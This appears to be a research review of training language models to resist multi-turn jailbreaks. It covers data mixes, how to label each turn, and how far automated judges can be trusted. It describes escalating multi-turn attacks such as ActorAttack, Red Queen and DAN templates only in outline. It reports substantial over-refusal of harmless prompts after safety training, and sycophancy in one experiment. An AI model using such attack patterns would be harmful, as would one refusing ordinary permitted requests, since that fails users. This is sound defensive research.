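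Researchers used DPO to improve the safety of Zephyr 7B, a helpful chat model with weak safety training. They collected 3,808 single prompts that the model had answered badly, paired each bad answer with a safer one from GPT-3.5, and added these pairs to about 62,000 general ones. The safety pairs made up just under 6% of the mix, and none contained a multi-turn conversation.

The model still became safer in five-turn conversations. Its safety scores rose at every stage. Its replies continued to become less safe as a conversation went on, but they deteriorated sharply in fewer conversations. In the previous section, DPO on single-turn pairs did little to make models such as Llama 3.1 8B safer in conversation. Those models already had safety training, whereas Zephyr often gave unsafe answers to single prompts, so it had much more to gain from basic examples.

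The improvement came with more false refusals, which Zhang and colleagues play down in their summary. On XSTest, the model refused 40 of 250 harmless prompts (16.0%), up from 7 (2.8%). They note that the new rate is close to GPT-4's 13.2% and well below the 26.8% of Llama 2's largest chat model.

### The missing experiment on the multi-turn share

No published study appears to vary the share of multi-turn attacks in the safety data while keeping the total amount of that data fixed. In the experiments above, researchers added conversations to general data, so the amount of safety data and the number of turns changed together. Hu and colleagues came closer by training one model on single prompts and another on conversations, but they tested no mixtures of the two. Developers therefore have no direct evidence on whether a tenth or half of the attacks should be multi-turn.

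*ShallowDefend* (2026) varies a different ratio, the balance of harmful and harmless dialogues in the training data for a multi-turn defence. More harmful dialogues made the Llama model more robust against human red-teamers, but made over-refusal and answer quality much worse. More harmless dialogues reduced over-refusal only slightly. The model already did so well on the automated safety tests that they couldn't show a difference between the mixes. A study of the multi-turn share could have the same problem, and would need attackers strong enough to reveal a difference.

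*TurnWise* (2026), a study of general chat ability, shows what a more controlled comparison might look like. It adds the same ordinary conversations to a model's SFT data in four versions, cut to a maximum of one, two, four or eight user messages. On one of its multi-turn tests, the model scored 10.0 without the added data and 16.9, 20.7, 21.3 and 20.7 with the four versions. Conversations cut to a single exchange therefore produced about 60% of the gain. The second turn added most of the rest, and longer conversations added almost nothing. When the same comparison used DPO, all the scores were between 37.4 and 39.3, with no clear benefit from extra turns.

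If safety data worked the same way, much of the benefit credited to multi-turn attacks would come from new requests and better answers, and most of the rest from short conversations. But an attack may not be recognisable until the fourth or fifth message, whereas ordinary conversations are useful from the first, so cutting an attack to one turn would often remove both the harmful request and the refusal. Repeating the experiment with safety data would require presenting each request both as a single prompt and as a conversation, then varying the proportion of each while keeping the requests the same.

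## Which turns of a conversation should be trained on?

When an attack is spread over five messages, the model replies five times, and a developer who wants to train on the conversation has to decide what each reply should have been. In the table below, a user moves gradually from a harmless question to an openly harmful request. The last three columns show what the model would learn from three ways of preparing the same conversation.

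| Turn | Risk, given the conversation so far | Only the last reply corrected | Every reply a refusal | Each reply judged separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Nothing | Refuse | Help |
| 2 | Low | Nothing | Refuse | Help |
| 3 | Moderate | Nothing | Refuse | Help with the harmless part |
| 4 | High | Nothing | Refuse | Refuse |
| 5 | Openly harmful | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

If only the last reply is corrected, the model learns to refuse late. Nothing in the data discourages an earlier reply, such as one at turn 4, that may already have given the user most of what they wanted. This assumes that the loss covers only the final reply, as it does in *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?*, a 2026 study of role-playing dialogue.

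If every reply in a multi-turn attack is a refusal, the model learns to refuse harmless openings. Suppose one in a thousand conversations that open with a question about how fraud works is an attack. A model that refuses at turn 1 rejects 999 harmless users to stop one attacker it could have stopped at turn 4.

Judging each reply separately avoids both problems, but someone or something has to decide where helping should stop.

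### Picking out risky middle turns

*MUSE* uses a search program to make that decision. The training data come from simulated attacks on Llama 3 8B, with harmful requests taken from BeaverTails. The program explores many ways each conversation could continue and arranges them in a tree. For every user message in the tree, it counts N, the number of simulated conversations that passed through that message, and Q, the number of those that ended in an unsafe answer. A middle turn counts as high-risk if

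```
Q / N  >  τ
```

If 20 simulated conversations pass through a message and 12 of them end badly, the ratio is 0.6. With a threshold τ of 0.5, the model's reply to that message would enter the training data, even if the reply itself is harmless.

The paper gives τ as 5, which can't be right because the ratio never exceeds 1. The value may be a slip, since 5 is also the cut-off on the ten-point scale GPT-4o used to judge answers. Without the correct value, readers can't tell how risky a turn had to be.

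Each training example contains a conversation history, the model's original reply and a safer rewrite of that reply. For a successful attack, the history is the whole conversation followed by the harmful request in plain words. For a risky middle turn, the history ends with that turn's user message. Both kinds of example use an ordinary DPO loss, with the rewrite as the preferred answer.

The researchers compared this with what they call standard DPO. The table gives the average ASR over three multi-turn attacks, followed by the results for one of them, ActorAttack.

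| Model | Before training | Standard DPO | With risky middle turns | ActorAttack, standard DPO | ActorAttack, with risky middle turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 20.3% | 2.8% | 0.8% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 22.8% | 5.0% | 4.2% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.2% | 37.7% | 26.2% | 38.5% | 14.5% |

On the two Llama models, standard DPO accounts for nearly all the improvement. The scores move in steps of half a point, which implies 200 test requests, so training on the middle turns made a difference of one to six requests per attack. The extra gain is much larger on Qwen, but most of it comes from ActorAttack. On the other two attacks, it is 3.5 and 7 points.

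Even the Qwen result may not be due to the choice of turns. The paper doesn't specify what data the standard DPO models trained on, so they may have had fewer examples. When He and colleagues added risky middle turns to their own preference data for the same Qwen model, its average multi-turn ASR fell only from 9.64% to 9.01%. In their test of the MUSE method on Qwen, ActorAttack succeeded 30.8% of the time, about twice the rate in the table.

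The costs are also unclear, because the researchers didn't test for over-refusal and they mention no harmless conversations in the training data. All three models scored lower on MT-Bench, a test of general chat ability, when trained with the middle turns than with standard DPO. The largest drop was from 6.96 to 6.71, on Llama 3 8B. The differences are small, but they might appear if the models had become more cautious in ordinary conversation.

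A more basic problem with correcting early turns is hindsight. The model that writes the safer reply is shown the harmful request that the conversation is heading towards, but the model in training is shown only the messages so far. It may therefore learn to give a guarded answer to a question that, at that point, looks just like a student's or a journalist's.

*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports that harmfulness is harder to detect in a model's activations during the early turns of an attack than during the middle and late ones, possibly because later messages are more explicit. This suggests that early turns often don't contain enough information to identify an attack. If a model can't tell an attack from an innocent conversation at turn 2, training it to be careful at turn 2 of every attack will also make it more careful with innocent users.

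### Crediting a reply with what follows

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MTSA*, judge early replies differently, by how the conversation turns out. They object to training on the last reply alone because the histories in such data contain the untrained model's replies. After training, the model replies differently, so its conversations no longer resemble the ones it learned from. They also argue that harm accumulates over a conversation, so the last reply is only part of the problem.

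Guo and colleagues alternate between training an attacker and training the chat model, for three rounds. Each round uses 600 harmful goals, with conversations of up to five turns, and 1,000 harmless prompts from UltraChat. To find out how much one reply matters, they take two possible replies to the same history, continue the conversation from each, and score the two endings with a reward model that weighs safety against helpfulness. In the first round, when the chat model is still fairly unsafe, they get the better reply by rewriting a harmful one using a safety instruction. In later rounds, they sample several replies from the chat model.

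The chat model then trains on the loss

```
loss = [ (1/η) × ( change in log π(reply A) - change in log π(reply B) )
         - ( R(ending after A) - R(ending after B) ) ]²
```

where R is the reward for an ending, η is a constant, and each change is measured from the start of the round. The formula as printed squares only the difference in rewards. The text describes a least-squares problem, though, so the square should cover the whole expression, as it does here.

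Suppose the model could answer the message at turn 3 either carefully or eagerly, and the conversation would end with a reward of 0.8 after the careful reply and 0.2 after the eager one. With 1/η at 0.1, the loss starts at 0.6², or 0.36. It reaches zero when the careful reply's log-probability has increased by 6 relative to the eager reply's, and rises again if the gain exceeds 6. DPO has no such stopping point, and its loss would be the same whether the final rewards differed by 0.6 or 0.01.

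If both endings earn the same reward, the loss starts at zero and training does not change the balance between the two replies. This matters most for harmless openings. Once the model has learned to refuse at turn 4, a helpful answer at turn 1 no longer leads to a bad ending, so there is little reason to discourage it. In MUSE, by contrast, the risk ratio reflects how Llama 3 8B behaved before any training.

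The estimate is noisy because the same reply can lead to a good or bad ending depending on what the attacker tries next. Guo and colleagues accept this noise because they think the alternative, a separate model that predicts future reward, is often unsatisfactory in conversations.

The table shows the results for Zephyr 7B, one of the two chat models they trained. Every row gives the percentage of harmful answers except the last, where higher is better.

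| Test | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The project's own attacker | 74.5 | 42.5 | 30.5 | 23.5 |
| ActorAttack | 43.5 | 24.5 | 17.0 | 12.5 |
| Red Queen | 57.5 | 31.0 | 24.5 | 19.5 |
| CoSafe, a fixed set of multi-turn questions | 41.2 | 27.6 | 21.8 | 18.8 |
| BeaverTails, single prompts | 24.5 | 16.5 | 14.0 | 11.5 |
| General chat ability (MT-Bench) | 6.76 | 6.72 | 6.74 | 6.78 |

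The first round produced more than half of the improvement on every safety test. The model also became much safer against ActorAttack and Red Queen, which supplied none of the training conversations, so it learned more than how to recognise the attacker used in training. On Llama 2 7B, the success rate of the project's own attacker fell from 50.5% to 24.0%.

Guo and colleagues also trained Zephyr with MART and HARM, the two automated red-teaming systems described earlier. After three rounds, their own attacker succeeded 48.5% of the time against the MART version and 52.5% against the HARM version. This comparison favours MTSA because its chat model had trained against earlier versions of the same attacker. The gap is smaller on CoSafe, with 18.8% for MTSA and about 26.8% for each of the others.

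These results show that the whole system works, but not how much the earlier turns contribute. The MART and HARM versions differ from MTSA in their attackers, data and objectives. A further comparison with SFT, DPO and another preference method favours MTSA, but it changes the training objective as well as the choice of turns. Guo and colleagues estimate that MTSA uses 1,176 tokens for training and 982 for generating continuations, about 20% more in total than the 1,792 needed to train on the last turn alone. They give no safety scores for a matching model trained only on last turns.

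Results from models that accept images are less encouraging. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning method that also accounts for individual turns. Without the rest of the project's training, the method modestly improved safety and helpfulness, but its gains were not significantly different from those of other methods.

The evidence on over-refusal in MTSA is contradictory. The results table shows Zephyr's rate of wrongly refusing XSTest prompts falling from 28.3% to 23.1%, but the text reports a 5.62% increase in over-refusal. The starting figure is also odd, since Zhang and colleagues found that Zephyr refused only 2.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. These numbers are not good evidence that MTSA either increases or reduces over-refusal.

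### Labelling the first bad reply

A simpler rule is to leave every reply alone until the first harmful one. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule on a guard model, a separate model that reads a conversation and classifies the latest reply as safe or unsafe. The paper studies AI companions, chatbots that play a friend or partner, and the harms it covers include manipulation and control as well as help with dangerous requests.

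They collected simulated conversations in which a companion behaved badly, and a judge model marked the bad replies. Each conversation supplied up to two examples. They labelled the part ending just before the first bad reply as safe and the part ending with that reply as unsafe, and discarded everything after it.

The position of the first bad reply varies widely. Only 16.4% of the seven-turn conversations that went wrong did so at the first reply, and 43.6% did so after the third. If the whole conversation is labeled "unsafe", the guard model may learn to associate that label with several good replies.

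Liao and colleagues trained one guard model on conversations cut at the first bad reply and another on whole conversations. Both used the same base model and settings, with 6,813 safe examples and 10,033 unsafe ones. Cutting the conversations lowered the false-positive rate, the share of safe test examples wrongly flagged, from 45.90% (151 of 329) to 27.05% (89 of 329).

Some of this improvement came from flagging fewer examples overall. The published accuracy figures imply that the model trained on whole conversations caught about 424 of the 528 unsafe test examples (80%), while the first-bad-reply model caught about 390 (74%). The latter's overall accuracy was still 3.26 points higher, at 73.51%, because it raised 62 fewer false alarms and missed only 34 more unsafe examples. The test may also favour the first-bad-reply model, because the test conversations end at the same kinds of points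 as its training examples.

A chat model might not benefit in the same way, because its task is harder. It must decide what to write before the harm exists, whereas the guard model judges a reply that already exists. The guard model also only has to output a label, but a chat model needs a better reply to learn from, so the result depends on who writes that reply and how. Finally, a chat model's refusal at turn 3 changes what the user writes at turn 4, while a guard model's verdict doesn't change the conversation it is reading.

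Chat models trained by SFT on SafeMTData, which follows almost the same rule, refused far more harmless prompts than they did before. Putting the refusal in the right place is evidently not enough to prevent over-refusal.

### Harmless conversations as a counterweight

The training data is probably missing conversations that begin like attacks but stay harmless to the end, the multi-turn counterpart of harmless single prompts that look like attacks. The general UltraChat dialogues that Guo and colleagues used are unlikely to fill this gap because few of them touch on sensitive subjects.

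The safe examples in *CompanionSafe* come closer to showing a risky-looking conversation that ends well, since they share their openings with the unsafe ones. But none of them shows one, because each was cut from a conversation that later produced a bad reply.

*TRACE*, the method that trains Llama 3.1 8B to assess the user's intent before each answer, does supply such conversations. Its training data contain 4,000 attack conversations, 2,400 ordinary ones on non-sensitive topics and 600 that are sensitive but harmless, or about one for every seven attacks. The researchers made the last group by taking prompts from OR-Bench and having a model write up to three earlier exchanges that lead gradually to each prompt.

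The labelling also follows the "judged separately" column of the opening table. A conversation of five turns becomes five examples, each ending with a different user message. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled every example "allow", "caution" or "decline", and the researchers replaced the original reply with a refusal only where the label was "decline". Each example stops at the current message, which should reduce the hindsight problem in MUSE. In the reinforcement learning that follows SFT, a flat refusal on a "caution" turn gets the same penalty as a harmful answer, so the model can't do well by refusing at the first sign of risk.

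On test attacks, the trained model waited for evidence, choosing "allow" 97% of the time at the first turn and "decline" 76% of the time at the seventh. Over seven multi-turn attacks, *TRACE* had an average attack success rate of 29.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 14.5% after reinforcement learning, compared with 44.4% for a version of Llama trained on XGuard-Train. *TRACE* also adds written reasoning, which may explain more of the difference than the labels do.

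The sensitive but harmless conversations may have helped limit over-refusal. On PHTest, a set of 2,077 harmless prompts that look harmful, the original model fully answered 93.2%. After SFT on attacks and ordinary conversations, this fell to 85.8%. Reinforcement learning, which added the sensitive conversations, raised it to 93.0% and also made the model safer. But the reward and the data changed at the same stage, and the researchers didn't train a version without the 600 conversations.

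They also measured over-refusal only on single prompts, so the effect on harmless conversations about sensitive subjects is unknown. They report that the model almost never detected signs of manipulation in harmless multi-turn conversations. This is reassuring if those conversations dealt with subjects such as drugs or fraud, but much less so if they resembled the ordinary conversations in the training data.

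*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026), a study of attack detection, shows why the choice of harmless conversations matters. It first used 183 harmless conversations written by Gemini 2.5 Pro on topics such as cooking, travel and hobbies, which made the detector look better than it was. It then switched to 2,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chat logs that includes harmless discussion of risky subjects.

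Real logs could be used for training as well as testing, because they contain follow-up questions and changes of subject that a model writing towards a fixed final prompt might not produce. A developer would have to screen them carefully, since WildChat also contains real attacks. *TRACE* used WildChat, but only for conversations on non-sensitive topics.

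## When does adding safety data fail to help?

Training a model on more safety data can make it less safe. Jiang and colleagues found a clear case of this when they trained Llama 3.1 70B on conversations from their Red Queen attack. They used direct preference optimization (DPO) on about 11,200 preference pairs, with 20 successful attacks for each combination of 40 scenarios and 14 categories of harm. In each pair, the rejected answer was the harmful reply from Llama 3.1 70B. The preferred answer came from Llama 3.1 405B, which was instructed to refuse and explain why the action was illegal.

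They then trained another version on the same pairs plus 11,512 from Anthropic's older harmlessness data.

| Training data | ASR, Red Queen | Reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | Instruction-following (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 37.9% | 55.1 | 34.9 |
| Red Queen pairs | 1.3% | 55.1 | 36.8 |
| Red Queen pairs and Anthropic pairs | 26.0% | 55.0 | 36.2 |

The larger set had twice as many pairs but lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by only a third as much. The scores for general ability hardly differ, so the extra data didn't simply damage the model.

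Jiang and colleagues blame unclear and conflicting preferences. Anthropic's crowdworkers followed their own intuitions about harm, so their choices don't reflect one consistent standard and may conflict with the Red Queen pairs. This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because Jiang and colleagues tried the combination on only one model size and never trained a model on the Anthropic pairs alone. We therefore can't tell whether the Anthropic pairs are unhelpful in themselves or only interfere with the Red Queen pairs.

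The test also favours the smaller set. Its 5,539 attacks don't overlap with the training data, but they come from the same attack family, so a model could reach 1.3% partly by learning to recognise the scenarios. The Anthropic pairs may have made the scenarios harder to recognise while helping against other attacks, but the published results for the trained models cover only Red Queen. They also don't cover harmless conversations that begin the same way, so over-refusal may explain much of the 1.3% result.

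The choice of checkpoint (a saved version of the model) could also have widened the gap. Jiang and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on part of the training set. If that part included Anthropic pairs, and the loss on those pairs stopped improving early, they may have picked a checkpoint that had learned less from the Red Queen pairs.

### What the older preferences contain

An audit of Anthropic's data supports the part of the explanation about unclear preferences. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 preferred answers from the harmlessness data, the part that Jiang and colleagues used. Only 11.8% refused for safety reasons or explained the harm. Another 43.7% were harmful, and the workers had chosen them only because the alternative was worse. The remaining 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed to answer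 properly, for example by repeating the question or printing stray symbols.

A model trained to favour these answers could learn to comply in a milder way or to write nonsense. In the Red Queen pairs, by contrast, the preferred answer is a clear refusal with an explanation.

*Elephant in the Room* (2024), a study of reward models, reports a similar share of harmful answers. It describes a cleaned version of the Anthropic data that leaves out pairs whose preferred answer is toxic, which removed 903 of the 2,307 pairs (39%) in one harmlessness subset. *SEAL* (2024) covers Anthropic's whole dataset, most of which concerns helpfulness, and finds refusals in 4.8% of both preferred and rejected answers, so overall the choices neither favour nor discourage refusing.

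The estimates depend on what counts as harmful. *Negating Negatives* (2024) uses a toxicity classifier and estimates that only 8% of the preferred answers in Anthropic's data are toxic. Such a classifier may miss a politely worded guide to shoplifting.

Estimates for PKU-SafeRLHF, another public preference set, differ even more. *Negating Negatives* reports that 33.88% of its preferred answers are toxic. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) had GPT-4o mini check the preferred answers against a written safety policy and found that 82.2% were unsafe. An unsafe preferred answer may still be the safer of the two, so their description of the labels as "effectively inverted" goes too far.

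Kumar and colleagues also found that 87.2% of the rejected answers in their Anthropic sample were safe, but this is weak evidence about the Red Queen experiment. Their sample had 49,388 single-turn pairs, more than the whole harmlessness set contains, so it must include many helpfulness comparisons, where a worker may have rejected a safe answer for being less useful.

Keeping only pairs with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one left about 12% of the original pairs from the two sources. The study didn't compare training on the cleaned pairs with training on the originals, so the benefit of cleaning is unknown.

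They did show that the training procedure affects how much a model benefits from the same pairs. They removed the built-in safety training from three chat models, then retrained them with DPO on the cleaned data. On three outside tests, the models gave harmful answers 23.5% of the time after ordinary DPO. The rate fell to 9.9% when training moved from easy pairs to hard ones and updated the reference model between stages. In a smaller comparison on two of the models, the staged method did at least as well with 75% of the pairs as ordinary DPO did with all of them. When extra data gives disappointing results, the training procedure may therefore be part of the reason.

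### Older public data in supervised fine-tuning

*WildTeaming at Scale* reports a similarly disappointing result with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The researchers added three older public sources to their general data: Anthropic's data, a preference set called Safe-RLHF, and the DAN collection of human-written attacks. The table compares the resulting model with one trained on the general data alone.

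| Test | General data alone | With older public safety data |
|---|---|---|
| ASR, direct requests | 59.1% | 66.0% |
| ASR, WildJailbreak's disguised requests | 71.0% | 67.7% |
| ASR, DAN templates | 66.0% | 27.3% |
| Refusals, harmful XSTest prompts | 79.5% | 72.0% |
| Refusals, harmless XSTest prompts | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| Win rate on ordinary instructions (AlpacaEval) | 75.9% | 70.4% |

The rise on direct requests is 11 more successful attacks out of 159, which could be chance on its own. But the model also refused 15 fewer of XSTest's 200 harmful prompts, so two tests suggest that it became slightly worse at refusing direct requests. On a larger set of HarmBench prompts, the ASR rose from 43% to 55% for illegal activities but fell from 77% to 69% for cybercrime.

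The model improved greatly on DAN because the test's templates come from the same collection as some of its training data, so it had already been trained on that style of attack. Its ASR on WildJailbreak's disguised requests fell by only 3.3 points.

The other two sources gave models little training on disguised prompts. The researchers counted an average of 1.8 disguise tactics per prompt in a sample of Anthropic's data and 2.1 in Safe-RLHF, compared with 6.3 in disguised prompts from real users. The benefit depended on the type of attack, as it did with SafeMTData, which protected a model in multi-turn conversations but made it more vulnerable to some single-turn attacks.

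A lack of disguised requests in the data can't explain the result on direct requests, where the full WildJailbreak mix brought the ASR down to 3.1%. *WildTeaming at Scale* suggests that the answers were the problem. Anthropic's data and Safe-RLHF were made for comparisons, so a preferred answer only had to be better than one alternative, but SFT trains the model to copy that answer. The researchers didn't test this explanation by rewriting the answers or by adding the three sources one at a time.

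### The same pair in three roles

Meta, by contrast, saw no harm from mixing public preference comparisons with its own when it built the reward models for Llama 2. It kept the public data in the hope that the reward models would generalise better and that the chat model would be less able to earn high scores with poor answers.

For SFT, however, Meta replaced millions of outside examples with a smaller number of its own and reported notably better results. Those examples were mostly general, but the contrast suggests that a reward model can use answers that a chat model shouldn't copy.

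Adding safety data can fail to help when both answers in a comparison are unsafe, as they were in 35% of Meta's safety pairs. Suppose a user asks for a scam email, and one answer gives a rough outline while the other gives a finished email. The annotator prefers the outline as less harmful, even though it is still unsafe.

Using an outline for a scam as a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) target teaches the model to write such outlines. If Meta had used every preferred answer in its safety comparisons as an SFT target, about a third of the examples would have taught the model to answer unsafely.

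A reward model learns from this pair only that the outline should score higher than the finished email. It might give a refusal 2, the outline 0 and the email -1, scores that also fit another pair in which a refusal beats an outline. During reinforcement learning, the chat model writes its own answers and gets the highest reward for refusing. The comparison between two bad answers has helped the reward model judge degrees of harm without training the chat model to copy either one. This works only if the data includes enough other pairs in which a refusal is preferred to a less harmful answer like the outline.

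Meta also recorded how strongly annotators preferred each answer and added a margin m to the reward model's loss:

```
loss = -log σ( r(x, y_chosen) - r(x, y_rejected) - m )
```

The margin is larger for clearer preferences. If the scores differ by 1, the loss is 0.31 with a margin of 0 and 0.69 with a margin of 1. Training therefore pushes the scores apart less for a narrow choice between two bad answers than for a clear choice between a scam email and a good refusal.

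DPO falls between these cases because it compares the two answers but changes the chat model itself. Suppose the model would refuse 50% of the time, write the outline 20% of the time and write the finished email 30% of the time. If training raises the outline rate to 40%, the rates of refusals and finished emails must fall by a total of 20 points. The whole drop could come from finished emails, or each rate could fall by 10 points, which would cut refusals to 40%. The training pair doesn't include a refusal, so nothing in it keeps the refusal rate from falling.

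Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, make the same argument about low-quality answers in general. They expect the opposite error, a good answer marked as rejected, to do less damage because a model usually has many other good answers available. In their experiments with a 160-million-parameter model, answer quality in the preference data affected DPO more than it affected reinforcement learning with a reward model.

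Their remedy is to score each preferred answer against the model's own answer and drop the pair if the model's own answer scores higher. This improved DPO's results. In the scam example, this filter would drop the pair if the model already refused and the reward model scored its refusal above the outline. But the comparison between the two training methods used ordinary instructions, so it supports the explanation but doesn't show that it holds for safety data.

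How the data were used could therefore explain why older preferences helped little in SFT and DPO but did no apparent harm in Meta's reward models. The amounts also differed greatly. Anthropic supplied half the pairs in the Red Queen mix, whereas Meta collected far more comparisons itself than it took from Anthropic's harmlessness data. Meta also didn't publish a comparison of reward models trained with and without the outside data, so a small loss could have gone unreported. A proper test would start from the same chat model and use the same pairs for SFT, DPO and reward modeling.

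*Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) reports that even varied, high-quality safety data doesn't consistently make a model safer. It gives two reasons for unsafe answers: the model may lack the knowledge to recognise the danger, or it may fail to respond safely to a harmful prompt. Safety training mainly addresses the second. For example, adding polite refusals to the training data may not help a model that hasn't learned that two household chemicals are dangerous together.

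### Answers from an older model

A good answer can also become outdated. A developer may reuse an older model's safety data to train a newer one, even though the newer model could write better answers. Irpan and colleagues tested this in their work on consistency training, which trains a model to answer a disguised request as it already answers the direct one.

One version of each model was trained on its own current answers and another on answers from the previous generation. Gemma 2 supplied the older answers for Gemma 3, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training sets were small, at 830 to 1,330 examples. The table gives ASRs on disguised requests from two outside collections, ClearHarm and WildGuard, and the share of WildJailbreak's disguised harmless prompts that each model answered.

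| Model and source of answers | ASR, ClearHarm | ASR, WildGuard | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, before training | 88.8% | 51.4% | 98.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B, older model's answers | 3.9% | 18.7% | 81.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B, own answers | 33.7% | 20.3% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B, before training | 76.4% | 55.5% | 97.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B, older model's answers | 6.1% | 17.4% | 69.9% |
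| Gemma 3 27B, own answers | 11.0% | 18.4% | 89.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, before training | 67.8% | 47.2% | 98.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, older model's answers | 11.2% | 13.9% | 87.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, own answers | 2.9% | 8.4% | 73.1% |

Safety training still worked with older answers. On both Gemma models, they led to lower attack success rates (ASRs) than the model's own answers, but also to more refusals of harmless prompts. On Gemini, they led to higher ASRs and fewer refusals of harmless prompts. The two sources of answers may therefore have mostly produced different levels of caution.

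The tuning could have contributed to this, because Irpan and colleagues chose the learning rate for each version using a score that combined safety and helpfulness. Two versions can have similar combined scores even if one is much more cautious. For Gemini, some other settings gave smaller safety gains with less over-refusal.

The effect on general knowledge was more consistent but small. Models trained on older answers scored lower on MMLU in all three comparisons: 64.3% against 65.9% for Gemma 3 4B, 81.1% against 82.7% for Gemma 3 27B, and 84.9% against 85.4% for Gemini. In a separate experiment, Gemini scored 90.3% before safety training. If the tests were comparable, safety training lowered Gemini's score by about five points whether the answers were older or newer.

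The damage can be much worse, as in the separate sycophancy experiment that trained Gemini on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Gemini's MMLU score fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, while training on its own answers left it at 89.1%. The main purpose of the training was to reduce sycophancy, but after training on the older answers, Gemini resisted only 81.4% of users' mistaken suggestions, down from 86.0%.

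Irpan and colleagues suggest that Gemma 2 and Gemini 2.0 Flash may not have been outdated enough to cause similar damage in the safety experiment. But a wide gap in ability between the model that writes the answers and the model trained on them can't be the only cause of such damage. Training on the same GPT-3.5 Turbo answers hardly changed the MMLU score of Gemma 2 27B, but it lowered that of Gemma 2 2B, the smallest and weakest model tested, from 61.0% to 52.8%.

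## How far can the measured gains be trusted?

Most of the attack success rates (ASRs) in these studies come from automated judges, and many come from fixed test conversations. Either choice can change an ASR by tens of points, as much as many of the training methods did.

### Harmful answers that the judge misses

For their Red Queen test, Jiang and colleagues had three people label 100 answers as harmful or harmless, and all three agreed on every answer. The researchers then compared these labels with the verdicts of six automated judges.

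| Judge | Agreement with people | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 71% | 39% | 9% |
| Classifier trained on Anthropic's preference data | 33% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama Guard | 49% | 75% | 3% |
| GPT-4o, earlier instructions | 53% | 72% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, new instructions | 94% | 6% | 6% |
| Llama 3 70B, new instructions | 96% | 6% | 0% |

The classifier labeled every answer harmless, so it was right only about the third of answers that were harmless. GPT-4o's agreement rose from 53% to 94% when only its instructions changed. Many of the missed answers gave a harmful plan along with a warning not to use it, and the warning seems to have misled the earlier judges.

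The effect on a reported ASR is simple to calculate:

```
measured ASR = true ASR × (1 - miss rate)
               + (1 - true ASR) × false-alarm rate
```

If the true attack success rate (ASR) is 50% and the judge misses 39% of harmful answers without raising any false alarms, the measured ASR is 30.5%. If the judge also flags 9% of harmless answers as harmful, as the keyword judge does, the measured ASR is 35%.

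A constant miss rate barely distorts the relative change in ASR from before to after training. At a miss rate of 39%, halving the true ASR from 50% to 25% also halves the measured ASR, from 30.5% to about 15%. But training can change how the model writes, and with it the judge's miss rate. Suppose the judge misses 6% of harmful answers before training and 39% afterwards, because the model has learned to attach warnings. If the true ASR is 50% both times, the measured ASR falls from 47% to 30.5% even though the model is no safer.

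Researchers can correct this error if people label a sample of answers to estimate the two error rates. They subtract the false-alarm rate from the measured ASR, then divide by one minus the sum of the two error rates. For the 35% above, this recovers the true rate of 26/52, or 50%. They need labels for both the original and the trained model, because the error rates may differ between them.

### False alarms and repeated tries

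Judges can also err in the other direction. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared automated verdicts with human labels on 596 answers. A dedicated safety classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, but 16.5% of the answers it flagged were harmless. Three general chat models used as judges caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers. For every 100 answers that people called harmful, the classifier would therefore flag about 117, and the least sensitive chat model would flag about seven.

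*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the worst results for automated judges. People labelled 6,642 answers that one judge had flagged as harmful, and found only 1,437 harmful, or about 22% (the paper seems to swap the percentages for harmful and harmless answers). On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other judges did little better than chance. These results exaggerate how bad judges are overall, because the sample leaves out all the plain refusals that the first judge correctly marked as harmless. The study also can't show how many harmful answers that judge missed, and it used only single-turn attacks.

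Even a small false-alarm rate matters when an attacker gets many tries and one flagged answer counts as a success. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, independently each time, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 18% of requests after 10 answers and on 64% after 50. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest reported ASR could make up to 10,000 tries per request, and it had the lowest ASR after correction for false alarms. False alarms could also inflate some of the very high rates for persistent multi-turn attackers.

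### Training against a judge

A judge's mistakes do more harm if the judge also supplies the training reward. *ShallowDefend* raises this objection to most earlier multi-turn defences, arguing that the model learns the judge's errors, which then raise its score on a test with a similar judge. In the MART experiment described earlier, the reward model that had selected the training data measured a much larger safety gain than human raters did.

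The method in *ShallowDefend* tries to avoid using a judge. At every turn, the model writes a short assessment of what the user wants, then the word "comply" or "refuse", and then its reply. Reinforcement learning rewards only the final turn. The reward is 1 if the model writes a reply and chooses "refuse" in a conversation built from a harmful request, or "comply" in an ordinary UltraChat conversation. A program can check the choice by comparing two words. For comparison, the researchers trained a second version that used the HarmBench classifier as the judge and let the model steer the user somewhere safe as a third option.

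Across five multi-turn tests, the rule-based reward raised the average share of safe replies from 59.9% to 90.4% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% on Qwen3 8B. The best competing methods, trained on the same data, reached 86.3% and 85.7%. Part of Qwen's gain did not require training, since asking the original model to use the new format raised its share of safe replies to 71.8%. Training also made Qwen refuse more harmless prompts, from 7.2% to 26.4% on XSTest and from 15.6% to 56.8% on a second over-refusal test.

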